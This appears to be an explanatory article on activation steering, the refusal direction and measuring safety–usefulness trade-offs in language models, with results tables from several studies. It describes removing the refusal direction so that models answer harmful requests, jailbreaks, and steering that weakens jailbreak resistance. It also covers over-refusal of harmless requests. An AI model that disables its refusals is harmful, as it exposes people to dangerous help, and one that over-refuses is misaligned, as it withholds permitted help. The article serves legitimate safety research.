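# The safety–capability frontier when steering interventions share internal directions

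## How steering works and what the refusal direction is

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes internally while producing text. It does not change the model's weights (the parameters learned in training), as fine-tuning does, or the input, as prompting does. It usually works by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state at a chosen point. Researchers have used it to shift sentiment, truthfulness, flattery of the user and many other behaviours. In safety research, its best-known target is refusal, the response developers train chat models to give to harmful requests.

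Steering a model towards refusal acts on whatever the model is computing, so it may stop some dangerous answers but also block harmless ones or lower accuracy on tasks unrelated to safety. How large these side effects are, and whether better engineering can avoid them, depends on what the steering acts on inside the model.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the steps. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adjusts the vector in turn, based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability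 for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The vectors inside the stack are the model's activations. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives the dimensions of some typical test models. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per activation. An activation is therefore a point in a space with several thousand axes, called activation space, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

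Layers add to an activation and do not replace it. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts read the current activation, compute something from it and add the result back. If a and m stand for what the two parts add, and x₀ for the vector from the lookup table, the activation after layer n is

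x = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

This running sum, which the formula simplifies by leaving out a rescaling step, is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as the shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) charts billions of candidate connections that run through it. A vector added to the stream at layer 13 is available to every component in the layers above, so a small intervention can change a whole answer and its effects are hard to confine.

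Steering's working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that how far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that all concepts are represented this way, from a weak version, that some are. They find considerable evidence against the strong version and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Steering needs only the weak version, provided it covers the behaviour being steered.

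### Making and adding a steering vector

The usual way to find a direction is to compare two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite or its absence. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations at the same layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

The result is a difference-in-means vector. Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common. Any average difference between them stays in the vector, whether or not the researcher intended it, so the choice of examples matters a lot.

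One of Braun's cases concerns a preference for quick rewards. The prompt offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options (A) and (B). Braun fed each prompt to Llama 2 7B Chat twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, so the two texts differed by a single letter. The steering vector was the difference between the two texts' layer 13 activations at that letter, averaged over 250 pairs. Panickssery and colleagues introduced this procedure, called contrastive activation addition, in 2024, and much of the later work on trade-offs uses it. An earlier method computed its vector from a single pair of texts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

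Applying the vector takes one line of arithmetic:

x′ = x + strength × v

Here x is the activation before the intervention and x′ the activation after it. A positive strength pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative one pushes it away, and zero has no effect. The procedure needs far less data than fine-tuning usually does and adds almost no computation when the model runs.

Steering strength has no natural unit, because activations are longer vectors in some models, and at some layers, than in others. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) needed a strength of 100 to make Google's Gemma 2 9B refuse nearly everything, while a strength of 2.5 did much the same for Llama 3 8B. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer, a ratio that can be compared between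 models.

Researchers also use a second operation, projecting a direction out, which removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction and keeps the part at right angles to it. Unlike addition, which shifts every activation by the same amount, projection shifts each activation by the size of the part it removes, so an activation with no part along the direction doesn't change.

A toy example with two axes instead of 4,096 shows both operations. Take the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the activation (2, 1). The extent of the activation along the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding the direction at strength 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), whose extent is 5. Projecting the direction out of the original activation gives (0.8, −0.6), whose extent is 0. Suppose an unrelated ability depends only on the first coordinate. As a side effect, adding the direction changes that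 coordinate from 2 to 3.8, and projecting the direction out changes it from 2 to 0.8.

Braun calls directions that interfere in this way "entangled"; only directions at right angles to each other can change independently. Perfect independence is probably rare, because models seem to represent many more concepts than their activation space has axes, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis. A space with 4,096 axes has room for only 4,096 directions that are all at right angles, so if the hypothesis is right, the directions for most concepts can be nearly perpendicular at best.

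The side effects of steering may come from interference. A large shift may also push activations outside the range on which the later layers were trained, making the text worse. Braun presents both explanations as hypotheses, and under both, damage should increase with steering strength. Consistent with this, experiments have found that steering worsens a model's writing at large strengths but does little damage at small ones.

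### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless instructions, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones.

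Intervening on this direction could both induce and suppress refusals. A direction that merely accompanied refusal, for example by marking an unpleasant topic, would let an observer predict refusals but would give little control over them. Still, Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering is evidence of causal influence but falls short of an explanation, because one intervention can change several features at once and produce the behaviour by an unintended route. The direction also may not be the only one that works, and Joad and colleagues have since found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

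The paper is important for the question of trade-offs because it tested capability. After removing the direction, Arditi and colleagues ran the models through standard benchmarks of the time. Scores barely moved on MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), but fell on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The paper describes the intervention as having "minimal effect on other capabilities".

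The evidence does not show that refusal is separate from a model's other abilities, or that developers can adjust safety without affecting those abilities. The benchmark scores come only from removing the refusal direction, whereas a developer who wants a safer model would strengthen it. Exam questions also reveal little about whether a model will still help with an ordinary request that sounds alarming.

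Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The opposite failure, complying with a harmful request, is often caused by a jailbreak, which is an input designed to make a model comply when it would normally refuse, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. Attackers who have a copy of the weights can also tamper with the model directly. Arditi and colleagues found refusal easy to disable, which they took as a sign that current safety training is brittle. People steer models towards refusal mainly to defend against jailbreaks, and over-refusal is the most immediate drawback.

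### Splitting activations into features

A difference-in-means vector is a single arrow, and its construction gives no account of what went into it. The sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a model's activations, offers a more detailed view. Its first half, the encoder, assigns an amount to each of a very large number of features. Its second half, the decoder, holds one direction for each feature and tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum:

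x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here the f's are the amounts, the d's are the directions and b is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the total of the amounts. The second penalty makes nearly all the amounts zero for any given token, and the few nonzero ones tend to correspond to something a person can name.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that this works on a large commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Some represented people and places, others errors in code, deception or sycophancy. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. The features also work as steering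 vectors. For *Golden Gate Claude*, a 24-hour online demonstration, Anthropic turned up the bridge feature, and the model brought the bridge into conversations about other things.

The decomposition is far from complete. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, roughly 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers also say they have no rigorous way to check whether the features match the computations the model performs.

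Sparse autoencoders make it possible to identify which features a steering vector moves, and to steer with a chosen few. Joad and colleagues picked the ten features that best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones, averaged their directions and steered with the result. Refusals rose on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, just as they had with ordinary difference-in-means vectors. Features picked at random had much weaker effects, so the rise came from features tied to refusal.

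The experiment with ordinary vectors shows that steering can cancel a gain in safety with an equal loss in usefulness. Joad and colleagues assembled 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group and therefore responded correctly to half of the 200. Steered at full strength along a direction taken from safety refusals, Gemma 2 9B refused all 200. It was now right on every harmful prompt and wrong on every harmless one, so its accuracy was still 50%. At this extreme the model has almost stopped answering, and weaker settings produce fewer refusals of both kinds. Other vectors, other layers, or a rule that applies the vector only to some inputs might do better. The remaining question is which combinations of safety and usefulness a developer can reach if one internal shift moves both.

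## What counts as safety and what counts as usefulness

The Pareto frontier is the set of best attainable combinations of safety and usefulness. An intervention is on the frontier if no other allowed intervention scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Which interventions are on the frontier can therefore change if the developer measures safety or usefulness differently.

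In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used a difference-in-means vector to steer the small model Gemma 2 2B to refuse fewer harmless requests. The share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered rose from 63% to 81%, and the share of plainly harmful requests that got a safe response rose from 92% to 96%. The steered model is better on both measures, so the original is no longer on the frontier. But for harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks, the share of safe responses fell from 60% to 44%, so neither version is better on every measure once jailbreaks are included.

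Adding an axis can put an intervention back on the frontier, but it can remove one only if another intervention had exactly the same scores on all the old axes. A developer who measures more properties will therefore tend to find fewer ways to improve one without making another worse.

### Six properties to measure

Tests of safety steering cover some mix of these properties:

- Refusal of plainly harmful requests, where the wording makes the harm obvious.
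- Resistance to jailbreaks, which is how often the model still responds safely to them. Many papers report the opposite number, the attack success rate.
- Over-refusal, usually on harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as those in the common test set XSTest.
- Capability, such as accuracy on the MMLU exam questions or the GSM8K word problems.
- Fluency, meaning whether the text is readable. Some researchers compute perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text, and others have a second model grade it.
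- Other safety properties, including truthfulness, social bias and flattery of the user.

Usefulness combines capability with willingness to answer harmless requests, so a model can become less useful by making more mistakes or by refusing more often.

The scoring method also affects how safe a model appears. Many researchers count refusals by searching the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Others use a classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard to judge whether the answer is harmful. Both methods handle clear refusals and clearly harmful answers well. They disagree about a garbled answer, which the phrase search doesn't count as a refusal but the classifier judges harmless because it has no usable harmful content.

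### Less over-refusal, weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé call steering specific when it changes only what the developer intends, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives. For example, a model steered to reduce over-refusal should still refuse plainly harmful requests. Robustness specificity means that this related behaviour also survives under changed conditions, such as a jailbreak. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, most included some check of general specificity, two included a check of control specificity (one of them partial), and none included a check of robustness specificity.

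They tested five methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Besides difference in means, they used a linear probe, which trains a classifier to separate two sets of activations and takes its weights as the direction. A supervised steering vector is trained directly to make the desired answers more likely, and ReFT-r1 combines the probe with the supervised vector. Partial orthogonalisation computes one vector for false refusals and another for justified ones, subtracts some of the overlap from the false-refusal vector, and projects the result out of the activations.

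Each vector came from 256 training examples, including harmful requests paired with refusals to make the vector less likely to weaken justified refusal. The researchers then chose the strength that produced the widest gap between answers to harmless requests and answers to harmful ones on a separate validation set. For the jailbreak test, they combined each of 25 jailbreak prompts with each of 100 harmful requests to produce 2,500 disguised requests.

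The scores below are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the four models. PHTest and the hard part of OR-Bench are sets of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

| Method | PHTest answered | OR-Bench answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84 | 43 | 55 | 45 | 97 | 55 |
| Difference in means | 92 | 58 | 48 | 50 | 93 | 27 |
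| Linear probe | 94 | 75 | 55 | 47 | 87 | 25 |
| Supervised vector | 88 | 22 | 47 | 48 | 98 | 36 |
| ReFT-r1 | 89 | 48 | 58 | 51 | 94 | 32 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 93 | 100 | 54 | 47 | 94 | 30 |

With partial orthogonalisation, the model answered every OR-Bench request and lost only three points of safety on plain requests and one point on MMLU. But its resistance to jailbreaks, shown in the last column, fell from 55 points to 30, so leaving out that column would make the tradeoff look better than it is.

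Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method in the study, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. The paper's text gives losses of 35% to 55% for Llama 3.1 8B because it expresses them as a share of the original score. Most changes in capability and in plain refusal were too small to be statistically significant. The ranking also depends on which over-refusal test is used, since the linear probe and partial orthogonalisation are one point apart on PHTest and 25 points apart on OR-Bench.

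Leaving the harmful requests out of the training examples made little difference, so protecting plain refusals evidently does not protect against jailbreaks. The choice of strength did not take jailbreaks into account either. A developer could include jailbreaks when choosing it, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the result may not carry over to new attacks. They also offer an explanation for the losses, based on a two-dimensional plot of activations from Qwen2.5 7B in which harmful requests with a jailbreak attached moved markedly towards the harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region will then affect both.

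They found the same problem in a test unrelated to refusal, which aimed to make models rely on a supplied passage over their own memory when the two conflict. Steering Qwen2.5 7B with difference in means raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 55% to 80%, while accuracy without any passage fell only from 42% to 40%. But when the passage covered a related topic and did not answer the question, such as one about the 1996 basketball championship for a question about 1994, accuracy dropped from 25% to 4%. Steering had apparently made the model rely on passages in general, including unhelpful ones.

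*Steering Externalities* reports higher jailbreak risk from steering vectors made for benign aims, such as better truthfulness or reasoning. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that attack success rose by up to 57% or fell by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour steered. It attributes these changes to overlap between the vectors and the directions involved in refusal.

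### Effects on other safety properties

A steered model might refuse the requests it should and still become more biased or more inclined to flatter. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built the *STEERINGSAFETY* benchmark to catch such changes. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B towards one goal at a time and then measured the models' other behaviours. The goals were fewer refusals of harmful requests, fewer invented or unsupported statements (hallucinations), and less social bias.

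The benchmark covers five steering methods. One projects out a difference-in-means direction, and affine concept editing is a variant that also uses a reference point. Contrastive activation addition comes from Panickssery and colleagues. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation. Linear artificial tomography, as used in the benchmark, adds its directions at a series of layers.

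To summarise the side effects, Siu and colleagues define a quantity they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

The average covers all datasets outside the steered goal. Because the changes are squared, an improvement counts as much as a loss, so a high value means that steering had large effects, not necessarily harmful ones. The value also doesn't show how the changes were distributed across datasets. With 16 datasets, entanglement is 10 whether one dataset changes by 40 points and the rest stay the same, or all 16 change by 10 points.

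Entanglement on reasoning tests stayed below 2% in every case. It was much higher for social behaviours, such as flattery and attempts to prolong the conversation, and for moral and political judgement. The highest values were above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models. A researcher who measured side effects only with reasoning tests would have missed most of the entanglement.

The benchmark's final version, *SteeringSafety*, appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 with the same methods and models. The preprint grouped 17 datasets into seven "perspectives", and the final version groups 18 into nine. Much of that growth probably comes from regrouping, since an intermediate version already had nine perspectives with 17 datasets. The main finding did not change, and the largest loss on social behaviours was 76% in both versions. The final abstract adds that steering a model to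 stop refusing worsened moral and similar judgements by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 21% to the right or 19% to the left, depending on the model.

Political views are awkward as an axis because neither direction is an improvement. Siu and colleagues report the share of left-leaning answers, a convention they say they picked arbitrarily. Maximising this share makes no sense, but a developer could limit how far it may move from its original value.

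Side effects also varied between models. After steering against refusal, Llama did far worse on explicit bias (agreement with toxic statements) and everyday morality, whereas Qwen hardly changed. In one Qwen experiment, reducing implicit bias (stereotyped guesses about people) made explicit bias worse. Developers therefore can't assume that side effects measured on one model will hold for another, or that reducing one kind of bias will reduce the other.

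Siu and colleagues steered only away from refusal, so their refusal results don't directly show what a model loses when it is made safer. Adding refusal could have different side effects. All the main results also depend on a filter that discards vectors with a large effect on ordinary instructions. Without the filter, steering against refusal or hallucination was at least as effective, but entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled.

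### Turning up a refusal feature

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a precise way to add refusal, since if one feature stands for refusal, a developer could turn it up and leave the others alone. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the output of the sixth layer and noted which features were active while the model refused one obviously dangerous request. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They tested candidates on 250 prompts, and feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect on refusals.

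They then held that feature at a fixed value throughout, whatever the input. If f is the feature's normal amount, d its direction and c the fixed value, the operation is

x′ = x + (c − f)d

On an exam question, where a refusal feature would normally be at or near zero, this adds almost the full c × d to the activation. The results for c = 10 and c = 12 appear below, in percent, next to those for a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. WildGuard is a test set with both harmful and harmless requests, many of them written to mislead the model.

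| Intervention | Harmful refused, WildGuard | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Harmless refused, WildGuard | Harmless refused, XSTest | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 55.9 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety prompt | 69.5 | 29.4 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

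Steering made the model much safer on both safety measures but much worse at everything else. At the higher setting, it scored 36% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The model never refused an exam question, so over-refusal does not explain the low score. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that features involved in refusal may be more entangled with general capability than researchers had assumed.

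Whether feature steering is on the frontier depends on how the developer measures safety and usefulness. If the measures are multi-turn attacks for safety and MMLU and GSM8K for usefulness, the safety prompt beats both settings of the feature on all three, so feature steering is not on the frontier. The higher setting is on the frontier if the developer also counts refusals of harmful WildGuard requests, where it beats the prompt by more than 26 points.

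### Why later autoencoder results look better

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, got better trade-offs by choosing features differently. They compared each harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak, recording features only at the tokens the two texts share. They discarded features that differed in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect the format of the jailbreak. They kept the remaining features that changed in a statistically consistent way over 2,020 pairs, and ranked them by the size of the typical change relative to its spread. Steering shifts the top-ranked features back towards their values in the undisguised request.

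Although the method uses an autoencoder to choose the features, the intervention itself is ordinary steering. If Δ₁ is the average difference for the first chosen feature and d₁ its direction, and so on for n features, the whole operation amounts to adding one fixed vector:

x′ = x + strength × (Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + Δₙdₙ)

Assogba and colleagues tested this on four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their safety score reflects how harmful the models' answers to jailbreaks are. They measured loss of usefulness on MMLU, fluency and IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, and looked for the safest setting that lost no more than 10 percentage points on any of the three. For Qwen2.5 7B, safety rose from 53% to 70%, compared with 57% for contrastive activation addition. The gains for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B were smaller, at 7 and 9 points, but still larger than those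 from contrastive activation addition. On Gemma 2 9B, the two methods scored almost the same.

The advantage is over other kinds of steering. On Qwen, latent adversarial training, a form of fine-tuning, reached 80% safety and lowered the average of the three measures by less than two points.

Assogba and colleagues point to the number of features and how they chose them to explain the contrast with O'Brien and colleagues. Strong protection in their tests often took tens or hundreds of features. *REINS* (2026), another paper on steering with autoencoder features, likewise treats a single feature as too small for a refusal signal spread across layers. Assogba and colleagues also have experimental evidence that selection matters. When they compared whole prompts on Llama and ranked features only by the size of the change, the model became safe but nearly useless.

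These explanations are plausible, but other differences between the two studies could also matter. They used different models, layers, autoencoders and safety tests. O'Brien and colleagues fixed a feature at a high value, while Assogba and colleagues added a shift based on measured differences. Neither group tested the other's method under its own conditions.

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measures. At their strongest settings, Assogba and colleagues reached about 99% safety on all four models, and three of the four lost no more than five points on MMLU. O'Brien and colleagues lost 33 points on MMLU at their higher setting. But Assogba and colleagues' strongest settings also lowered IFEval scores by 40 to 57 points and fluency by 80 points or more, and O'Brien and colleagues measured neither. The newer method seems to have nearly solved the problem only if usefulness is judged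 by MMLU alone. It preserves exam knowledge better, at least on most of these models, but it weakens instruction-following and, at high strength, fluency.

Over-refusal grew more slowly. On OR-Bench, willingness to answer harmless requests declined less than IFEval or fluency as safety increased.

### A model that refuses everything

A model that answers every request with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" gets a perfect score for refusing plainly harmful requests. Adding jailbreak resistance as a second axis doesn't reveal that the model refuses everything, because it refuses jailbreaks too. Measuring over-refusal reveals this, as it did for the steered Gemma model that refused all 200 of Joad and colleagues' prompts.

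Measuring fluency would not catch a model that refuses everything, since a refusal can be perfectly fluent. For this reason, Goyal and Daumé measured fluency on neutral requests, noting that a model that only declines could otherwise get a misleadingly high score. Assogba and colleagues graded the fluency of replies to harmful requests, where a polite refusal should earn full marks. Many of the other safety measures have a similar problem. Siu and colleagues, for example, score flattery as the share of replies without it, so a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

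Capability tests don't always detect over-refusal. A model that refuses to write out a solution fails GSM8K. On multiple-choice exams, however, some scoring programs only compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D, so the model writes no answer and cannot refuse. A model may also refuse selectively. O'Brien and colleagues steered a model that, at the higher setting, refused 68% of WildGuard's harmless requests but no exam questions.

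Some experiments treat universal refusal as success. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a steering test that aims to make the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and it counts refusals by looking for stock phrases. This is a reasonable way to check whether a set of features controls refusal, but a high score is not evidence of a good trade-off between safety and usefulness.

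A model that produces gibberish can't help anyone, but it could still get nearly perfect scores for safety, jailbreak resistance and over-refusal. A harm classifier will find almost nothing dangerous in its answers, whether or not the request is disguised. The model will also pass the over-refusal test if that test only looks for refusal phrases, because gibberish doesn't contain any.

At the strongest setting that Assogba and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5 7B, safety was 99.2% and MMLU fell only from 74.3% to 73.4%, but fluency fell from 99.8% to 6.1%. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments on the same model, the supervised steering vector reduced jailbreak resistance the least, by only 5 points. It also cut MMLU from 62% to 33% and made the text far less fluent, so some of that apparent resistance may just be incoherence. Over-refusal tests can catch both kinds of failure, but only if the scorer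 checks that the answer helps.

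## What a Pareto frontier is and why a strength curve is not one

The Pareto frontier is based on dominance. One steered version of a model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

A developer has no reason to choose a dominated version, however they weigh safety against usefulness. The versions that remain are the non-dominated set.

Dominance leaves many pairs unranked. If one version refuses 97% of harmful requests and 27% of harmless ones, and another refuses 94% and 20%, neither dominates the other. Two versions with identical scores don't dominate each other either, so both stay in the set.

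The non-dominated set among the tested versions is easy to compute. The Pareto frontier also depends on allowed interventions that nobody has tried, so it is much harder to know.

### Forty-four versions of Gemma

The setting at which Gemma 2 9B refused all 200 prompts was part of a larger sweep. Joad and colleagues made 11 steering vectors, each from a different kind of refusal. Some kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes, and others concerned requests that were incomplete, that the model couldn't carry out, or that treated it as a person. The researchers scaled the vectors to the same length and added each at strengths 10, 30, 60 and 100, which gives 44 operating points. At each point, they used the WildGuard classifier to count how many of the 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts the model refused.

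You can find the non-dominated points by sorting all 44 by harmful prompts refused, from most to fewest, and breaking ties in favour of fewer harmless refusals. You then go down the list and keep a point only if it has fewer harmless refusals than every point above it.

Fifteen settings refused all 100 harmful prompts. The best of them refused 66 harmless prompts and the other 14 refused at least 96, so only the best stays. Five settings refused 99 harmful prompts, and the best of these refused 56 harmless ones. Another five refused 98, but each also refused at least 65 harmless prompts, so all five drop out. By the end of the list, 38 points have gone and six remain:

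| Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Refusals used to make the vector | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 20 | Incomplete requests | 10 |
| 95 | 22 | Help with crimes | 10 |
| 96 | 24 | Over-refusal test set (XSTest) | 10 |
| 97 | 27 | Requests with safety concerns | 10 |
| 99 | 56 | Requests with safety concerns | 30 |
| 100 | 66 | Requests that treat the model as a person | 60 |

Refusing the last few harmful prompts means refusing many more harmless ones. Going from 94 to 97 harmful prompts refused adds seven harmless refusals, or a little over two for each additional harmful prompt. Going from 97 to 100 adds 39, or 13 for each. A developer still has to pick one of the six, which takes more information than dominance provides.

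### How much of this could be chance

With only 100 prompts behind each number, some of these differences may be accidental. If the true rate is p and the test uses n independent prompts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For an over-refusal rate of 0.24 and 100 prompts, the standard error is about 0.04, or four prompts. The first four rows of the table range from 20 to 27 harmless refusals. The standard error of the difference between 20 and 27 is about six, so a gap of seven could easily be due to chance. The four rows' harmful refusals differ by only three. The four settings are therefore statistically indistinguishable on these totals, and another sample of prompts could easily change their order or remove some of them from the set. All the settings were tested on the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could detect smaller differences than the totals can.

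The jump to the fifth row, by contrast, adds 29 refusals of harmless requests. That is more than four standard errors, so the increase is real. The jump also adds two refusals of harmful requests, but that is about one standard error and may be due to chance. Even 100 refusals out of 100 are compatible with a true refusal rate of about 97%.

The classifier also introduces errors. Joad and colleagues compared WildGuard's labels with those of three human annotators on answers to XSTest. WildGuard matched the majority label on 89.5% of the answers, and on 96.3% of those where all three annotators agreed. Many of the disputed answers asked for clarification or gave partial help, and the over-refusal rate depends directly on whether such answers count as refusals.

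### Why a strength curve is not a frontier

Researchers often vary the strength of one vector, plot safety against usefulness, and call the result a frontier, though it is here called a strength curve. Raj, for example, defines a "frontier" over the strengths of one vector at one layer, chosen beforehand for its effect on behaviour, and says that the method doesn't search layers and strengths together.

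A strength curve can contain settings that are worse than others on the same curve. The vector made from incomplete requests produced these results on Gemma:

| Strength | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94 | 20 |
| 30 | 92 | 38 |
| 60 | 94 | 47 |
| 100 | 98 | 88 |

Strength 10 dominates strengths 30 and 60, so half of this curve's points would not be on a frontier drawn from this curve alone. No other point on the curve dominates strength 100, but points from other vectors do, including one where the model refused 99 harmful prompts and 56 harmless ones. The six best points in the full sweep come from five vectors and three strengths, and no single curve contains more than two of them.

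Curves from different methods can also cross, and then neither method is better throughout. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, present "Pareto plots" of how strongly steered text expresses a concept against the text's quality. Their own method filters a steering vector to remove variation that the target concept shares with other concepts. They tested it at 11 strengths and one fixed layer per model.

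For personality traits, they picked the strongest effect that kept both fluency and relevance to the prompt above a threshold. With the threshold at 85 out of 100, their method raised trait expression by an average of 29% over the unsteered models, compared with 24% for Linear-AcT, a rival method that edits several layers. With the threshold at 90, their method raised it by 17% and Linear-AcT by 25%. Which method is better therefore depends on how much text quality the developer requires. A non-dominated set drawn from both methods could include settings from each.

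### The best tested and the best attainable

Testing more interventions can only improve the tested frontier or leave it unchanged. Every tested intervention is also an allowed one, so the tested frontier, measured by true scores, can move toward the attainable frontier but not past it.

Noise can make the measured frontier look better than anything attainable, because picking the best of 44 noisy results tends to favor lucky ones. Repeating the test on new prompts corrects this.

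A researcher needs only two good measurements to conclude that one setting dominates another, but concluding that no better trade-off exists requires an argument about every allowed intervention, because a single untested vector could refute that claim.

A sweep usually leaves a huge number of options untested. Joad and colleagues' sweep covers 11 vectors, four strengths and one layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap? (2026)* treats steering with a single vector as a search over layer and strength, and measures the search budget by the number of pairs tried. A coarse search soon finds a setting that works well for some concepts, but for others a small change from a good layer or strength loses much of the benefit. A bad result at one fixed layer may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong layer. For directions built from autoencoder features, Joad and colleagues did vary the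 layer and the tokens they steered, and the shape of the curves hardly changed. That is some evidence that the layer matters less for refusal, although they don't report the same check for the ordinary vectors.

*Learning Where to Steer* (2026) makes a more complete claim for other generative models. It starts with the set of outputs that a generator can produce from noise vectors up to a fixed length, and defines the best output in that set for each weighting of the objectives. It then bounds the distance between those best outputs and the ones its algorithm finds. The Gemma sweep has no such bound, so it is unknown how far its six points fall short of the attainable frontier.

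### Naming the allowed interventions

An attainable frontier depends on which interventions are allowed, and allowing more can move it. *AlphaSteer* (2025) illustrates this with strength sweeps for several methods. All of them blocked more jailbreaks as strength increased, but the comparison methods tended to make the model less useful, while AlphaSteer largely preserved its usefulness. AlphaSteer computes its shift from the activation, and the shift is close to zero when the activation resembles those from harmless training prompts. A fixed vector can't do this because it shifts every activation by the same amount. AlphaSteer's result comes from a larger set of interventions, so it is compatible with a steep trade-off among fixed vectors.

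Choosing between settings at random can enlarge the set of achievable outcomes. Suppose a developer steers a random two thirds of requests with the setting under which the model refused 100 harmful and 66 harmless prompts, and the rest with the setting under which it refused 97 and 27. On average, the mixture refuses 99 harmful prompts and 53 harmless ones. This dominates the fifth row of the table, where the counts are 99 and 56. The three-prompt difference is well within sampling error, but it shows how a point can drop off the frontier without any new vector.

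The same arithmetic puts a more ambitious claim in perspective. *OPIUM* (2026) optimises a steering vector for two goals at once, and describes its results as lying in the "Pareto-optimal region" of plots that compare it with ordinary steering and with projecting out the refusal direction. One of its tests measures compliance with harmless requests and attack success, both in percent:

| Model | Version | Harmless compliance | Attack success |
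|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unsteered | 56.29 | 32.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal vector | 38.36 | 14.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | OPIUM | 61.32 | 27.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 43.71 | 25.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal vector | 38.99 | 15.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OPIUM | 41.01 | 20.31 |

On Qwen, OPIUM dominates the unsteered model on these two measures, which is a real improvement. On Llama, none of the three versions dominates another. But applying the ordinary refusal vector to a random half of requests would give 41.35% compliance and 20.31% attack success, which is marginally better than OPIUM's result, so being non-dominated among these three versions is only weak evidence in OPIUM's favor.

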